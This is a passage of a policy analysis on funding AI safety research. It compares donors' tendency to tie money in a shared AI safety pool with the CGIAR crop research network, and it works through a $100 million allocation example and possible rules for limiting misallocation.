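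Tallinn's preferences also affect the process before any recommender draws a curve. He publishes his priorities as guidance and helps choose the recommenders. Most applicants must first win a small advance, called a speculation grant, from people picked by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. More than 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. SFF's published limits on countries are mainly legal. It can recommend nonprofits almost anywhere except in countries that the United States treats as adversaries.

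SFF describes the grants it announced in 2025 as general support, either for a whole organization or for a particular lab or program within it. The funder's preferences therefore determine who gets the money but not which experiments they run. The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, promised independence from its funders but held grantees to narrow projects and a one-year limit.

Tallinn has been the only funder of SFF's main rounds since 2024. SFF does not explain why the other funders stopped, and they may have found other ways to give. SFF has tried to attract outside money with *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists extra recommendations for other donors.

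It also introduced matching pledges in 2025, which made up $9.7 million of that year's recommendations. With a one-to-one pledge of $500,000, Tallinn adds a dollar for every dollar an organization raises elsewhere, up to that limit. Applicants who accepted part of their money this way got a higher score, because the formula counted the outside donations they would have to raise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had to find other donors to receive $1.4 million of its $1.6 million.

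The World Bank's matching at the CGIAR let other donors decide how the Bank's money was divided. SFF's matching pledges give outside donors less power because its recommenders first choose the organizations and cap the amount for each. An outside donor can release money SFF has already recommended but cannot redirect it to an organization that no recommender wanted.

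## Whether funders of a larger AI safety pool would tie their money

CGIAR donors heard for decades that untied money was better for research. Many of them agreed but still tied most of what they gave. Funders of a shared pool for AI safety research might do the same, depending on how closely they resemble CGIAR donors. But one network of crop institutes is a small sample, and many of its donors also pay into the Global Fund, which lets them earmark very little.

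Some symptoms of tied funding have already appeared. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) draws on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries. Researchers said they adapted their programs to the priorities funders would support, even when they thought other gaps were more serious. Funders said they coordinated case by case and that each had its own theory of how grants lead to results.

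### Proposals for a larger pool

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay for outside tests of their models through a common fund, which would choose and pay the testers. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the largest companies. Such a formula would set each company's contribution, which the CGIAR never managed to do for its donors, but the plan does not force any company to join.

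Other proposals rely on governments. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds, run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, to pay for research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries. Much of the money would presumably come from aid ministries, which include the CGIAR's main donors.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals, some of which include a joint laboratory where countries would pool money and talent. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* argues for a European institution modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member governments owe it dues every year. An AI institution funded by similar dues would have little trouble with tied gifts, but governments would first have to agree to pay the dues.

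The Paris Peace Forum asks only that funders and researchers agree on a roadmap for work on AI and cyberattacks, with each funder keeping its own mandate. The CGIAR began in 1971 with nearly the same arrangement, in which donors agreed to consult one another but kept control of their money. Funders are more likely to accept this plan than a treaty, but it would not stop them from tying their money.

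### Answering to voters and shareholders

Governments that fund AI safety have the same duty to taxpayers as governments that fund crop research, and most of them spend the money at home. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the German, Japanese and American institutes that test AI models don't fund outside research. Italy earmarked up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, and the money goes to companies as venture capital.

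But some governments do pool their money. Britain, Canada and Australia support the Alignment Project, and five foreign ministries share a cybersecurity fund with Craig Newmark's charity. That fund expected to award at least $3.5 million in 2026. These are small sums, and a minister who can easily pool $1 million might still have to show voters what a $100 million contribution bought.

Although companies answer to shareholders, OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million and says it did not influence how the project chose grants. OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would pay for more projects from a pool that experts had already reviewed. That makes an untied gift easier to approve, because the giver has a good idea of what it will buy. A pledge to a fund that has not yet invited proposals would be a harder test of a funder's willingness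 to give untied money.

Private philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have no voters to satisfy. Tallinn still publishes his priorities and weights his advisers' opinions, so a funder can want control even when it doesn't have to justify its spending to anyone.

### What the giver keeps for itself

CGIAR donors tied money partly because it brought them benefits that other donors didn't share, such as credit at home. AI funders would have a similar reason to tie their money, and they can gain more than credit. A government can build up its own institute, and a company can get tests and tools for its own models.

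OpenAI, however, argues that companies are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing, while outsiders should explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. A company that divides the work this way can get its private benefits from its own laboratory and leave its money in the shared fund untied. It can afford to do so. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the world invests about $400 in advancing AI for every dollar of philanthropic money for AI safety and security research.

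The CGIAR's experience is less encouraging. Its donors could also pursue their own aims elsewhere, through ordinary aid projects, but they still tied their CGIAR money.

For independent tests, though, a company gains more from giving untied money. A good result reassures regulators and customers only if they believe the company didn't choose the tester. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked fraud at Enron while Enron paid it millions in consulting fees. The CGIAR's donors had no comparable reason to give untied money, because a ministry that tied its gift to rice research was rarely the subject of that research.

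### Trust in the people who divide the money

CGIAR donors worried that managers would spend pooled money badly or use it to subsidize other donors' projects. AI funders could have the same worry about any new fund, since it would have no track record.

Outsiders also have reason to distrust an AI fund because companies may control it. The companies' association already runs the AI Safety Fund. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety standards body without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compared it to FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The plan concerns standards, not research grants, but it suggests that companies will join a shared body more readily when they run it. Governments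 and foundations might then tie their gifts to keep the companies from controlling the money.

An independent panel would help, but experts also disagree about individual proposals. The Paris Peace Forum cites a study of American medical research in which two reviewers of the same application agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. A funder could reasonably doubt that a panel's choices would be better than its own.

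### Disagreement about what works

Funders of AI safety probably disagree more than the CGIAR's donors did. Supporters of crop breeding could point to harvests and decades of studies of its returns. AI safety has no comparable record, and OpenAI concedes that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

Some people doubt that AI safety mainly needs more research. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the field mostly lacks enforcement and political will, and that governments should start with a treaty setting red lines. A funder who agrees would not put untied money into a research pool, however well run, but might tie a gift to policy work or stay out.

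This kind of disagreement is a better reason for tying money than a minister's wish for publicity, because several funders may catch what one committee misses. But they can also do this by running separate funds, and then the pool loses their money.

### Where AI safety differs from crop research

Very large funders have less reason to free ride. If three donors in the earlier four-donor example merged, $10 million of shared breeding would be worth 15 to the merged donor, compared with 12 from a regional project, so it would pay for breeding without being asked.

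A large funder also has less need of a pool. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged more than the CGIAR's income in 2023, although only part of the pledge is for AI safety (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). The foundation has chosen its own safety priorities, including independent testing and industry standards, and an OpenAI cofounder leads the work. If such a funder joined a pool, the managers might follow its wishes without a written condition, because they would depend on its money.

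They would have good reason to worry. A research fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months. The Paris Peace Forum recounts that the fund's grantees suddenly lost their support when FTX collapsed in 2022.

Newer donors may not spread this risk much. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic went public in November, according to the Associated Press. Donors whose fortunes depend on the same few companies may all cut their gifts at once, as the CGIAR's donors did, and pooling cannot protect against that.

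**Short time horizons.** The Paris Peace Forum reported that, early in 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that leading AI models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. One American philanthropy told the forum that it needed at least five months between a call for proposals and payment. At that pace, task length would double before the money arrived and grow about twelvefold from the call to the end of a one-year project. A contract that specifies the experiments in advance could be out of date before the work starts.

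Untied money is therefore worth more in AI safety than in crop breeding, because researchers can change course. But the field's fast pace may also make funders less willing to give it. A funder who thinks there are only a few years left may prefer to pick a project now rather than wait for a committee to agree on priorities. Short grants do less harm in AI safety than in breeding.

An AI safety pool would have no standing centers to support and would mostly pay for projects at universities and nonprofits. It could drop a line of research without closing an institute or offending a host government, which should make its priorities easier to enforce than the CGIAR's. That advantage may shrink as governments build national institutes that need money every year.

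The CGIAR's centers also maintained things that no project funder wanted to pay for, such as the genebanks. AI safety researchers have less shared infrastructure. A Swiss researcher told the Paris Peace Forum that people in the field broadly know what to study but lack a "shared, governed substrate" for making studies comparable. Without centers, a pool would need to pay for such infrastructure directly.

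Gifts of computing or model access, such as Amazon's cloud credits for the Alignment Project, are tied even without a written condition, whereas a ministry giving cash to the CGIAR could leave it untied. Most independent researchers also depend on access that a developer can withdraw, so the developer keeps some influence after the fund has made its grant.

A donor to crop research lost little when another country grew the new variety. An AI company might lose its lead if a safety method it funded also made a competitor's product more reliable. Suppose a result is worth 5 to each of two companies, but each loses 4 when the other gets it. The shared result is then worth only 1 to each, and both may prefer to do the research privately.

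Some results are more valuable when rivals use them. For example, two countries can check each other's compliance with an agreement only if both trust the method. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is about this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies certain verification methods, risk management standards and risk evaluations as areas of common interest to competitors. A pool limited to these areas would be more likely to attract untied money, but it would leave out much research on making AI systems do what people intend.

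Large funders would probably tie much of their money, though for somewhat different reasons than the CGIAR's donors. The inference is strongest for governments paying through development funds and weakest for companies paying for independent tests, because tying the money would make those tests less independent.

### A pool of $100 million

Suppose advisers want to divide $100 million among four programs. Funders have tied $65 million to particular programs and given $35 million untied. The table shows the results in millions of dollars. When the untied money can't fill every gap, the pool leaves the shortage in alignment theory, which has the largest gap.

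| Program | Target | Tied gifts | Gap-filling | Matching | Gap-filling after a funder reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 40 | 10 | 35 | 15.4 | 20 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 30 | 35 | 35 | 53.8 | 50 |
| Monitoring of AI systems | 20 | 15 | 20 | 23.1 | 20 |
| Shared infrastructure | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.7 | 10 |

Gap-filling misallocates only $5 million, because funders gave testing $5 million more than its target. Matching adds 54 cents to every tied dollar, which puts testing almost $24 million over its target and monitoring $3 million over, so it misallocates about $27 million.

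The example so far assumes that funders do not react to the gap-filling rule. Suppose the funder that gave $15 million for monitoring also wants more testing. It can move its whole gift to testing because it knows the pool will bring monitoring back up to $20 million. The pool has to take that money from theory, which falls to $20 million. Testing rises to $50 million, and $20 million is now in the wrong place.

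Under matching, the same move would leave monitoring with no money, so a funder that cares about monitoring would probably not change its gift. The advantage of gap-filling over matching shrinks from about $22 million to $7 million.

If all the tied money went to testing, gap-filling would misplace $35 million, more than matching did before any funder reacted. With the same gifts, matching would misplace even more, because it would put the entire $100 million into testing. Once the tied gifts are fixed, no other way of dividing the untied money misplaces less than gap-filling, but gap-filling can encourage funders to give differently.

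The pool could discourage this by announcing in advance how it will divide its money: $25 million for theory, $5 million for monitoring and $5 million for infrastructure. A funder that moved $15 million out of monitoring would then leave that program with only $5 million. But the pool would also be unable to help the program if the funder withdrew because of a budget cut.

The pool could also refuse tied gifts that push a program past its target. After the funder's move, testing has $20 million more than its target. If the funders gave that $20 million untied instead, the pool could meet every target. If they paid the testers directly, as CGIAR donors can pay centers, the four programs would get the same amounts as if the pool had accepted the tied gifts.

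### Rules that might limit the harm

Gap-filling is still the most useful rule the CGIAR tried, but it requires knowing what everyone else funds. The Paris Peace Forum found no shared map of existing grants for AI and cyber risks, so a public register of grants would have to come first. Funders may also resent a rule that cancels the effect of their choices.

**A protected sum for shared infrastructure** would guarantee money for test sets, secure computing and the staff to maintain them. The CGIAR protects money for its genebanks in this way. When budgets shrink, the cuts fall on everything else. The genebanks' $26.5 million was 9 percent of the programs' original 2025 budget and is 15 percent of their 2026 budget.

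Donors can also protect infrastructure with an endowment. By June 2026, Germany had given $83 million to the genebanks' endowment, Norway $34 million and Australia $20 million, according to the Crop Trust (2026). An endowment suits seeds because they remain useful for generations. Many of the tests that researchers write soon become too easy for AI models, so a fund that locked up $100 million and spent $4 million a year might be saving for infrastructure that nobody needs. A protected yearly budget with regular reviews makes more sense for AI safety.

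**Votes weighted toward untied money** would reward funders for giving up control of individual gifts. The CGIAR has weighted its council seats this way since 2016 (CGIAR, *Proposed approach to consider future SC composition*, 2023). Pooled money still fell to 22 percent of funding by 2019, although it might have fallen further without the weights. The CGIAR reviewed the seats again for 2026, using contributions from 2022 to 2024 (CGIAR, *System Council Funder / Temporary Voting Seat Reconciliation*, 2025).

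The rule would be riskier in a pool with few funders. CGIAR (2023) included the idea of a steeper scale that counted money for the whole system four times and money for an initiative twice. If the AI pool gave out votes on that scale and one funder supplied all $35 million of the untied money, that funder would have 52 percent of the votes, compared with 35 percent if every dollar counted equally. It could then set the targets by itself and direct its untied money wherever it wanted. A limit on any one funder's votes would prevent this but weaken the reward for the largest funders. Companies should have no vote on who tests their models, however much they give.

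**Full overhead on tied grants** has a stronger case because it stops untied money from subsidizing other funders' projects. If the $65 million of tied grants paid 8 percentage points too little for overhead, as in the earlier example of a center, there would be $5.2 million less for gap-filling, and theory would get $29.8 million instead of $35 million.

Many funders cap overhead, however. Mendes reports that the CGIAR's centers and central office have introduced full cost recovery, but that donors' policies still limit it. An AI pool would find it even harder to insist on full costs, because a university may accept a low rate to win the grant. Small nonprofits can't absorb the loss as easily, so the rule should probably allow for their actual costs instead of setting one rate for everybody. It should also apply to gifts in kind, since somebody has to pay the engineers who set up donated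 computing.

A funder that **earmarked its money for a broad program** instead of a single project could support testing without choosing the tests. Researchers could then change the experiments as AI models improve, which matters more in AI safety than it did in crop breeding. Funders that have to show results at home could still name the program they supported.

Broad earmarks don't keep the programs in balance, though. Every tied gift in the $100 million example was for a whole program, and testing still got too much. Funders may also find programs too broad, as some CGIAR donors did. It is also uncertain how much a broad earmark changes the research. A 2026 study by the Research on Research Institute, cited by the Paris Peace Forum, found that thematic programs shift the direction of research gradually, and by about as much as untargeted funding does. If that holds for AI safety, funders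 would gain less influence from broad earmarks than they expect, and might ask for project contracts again.
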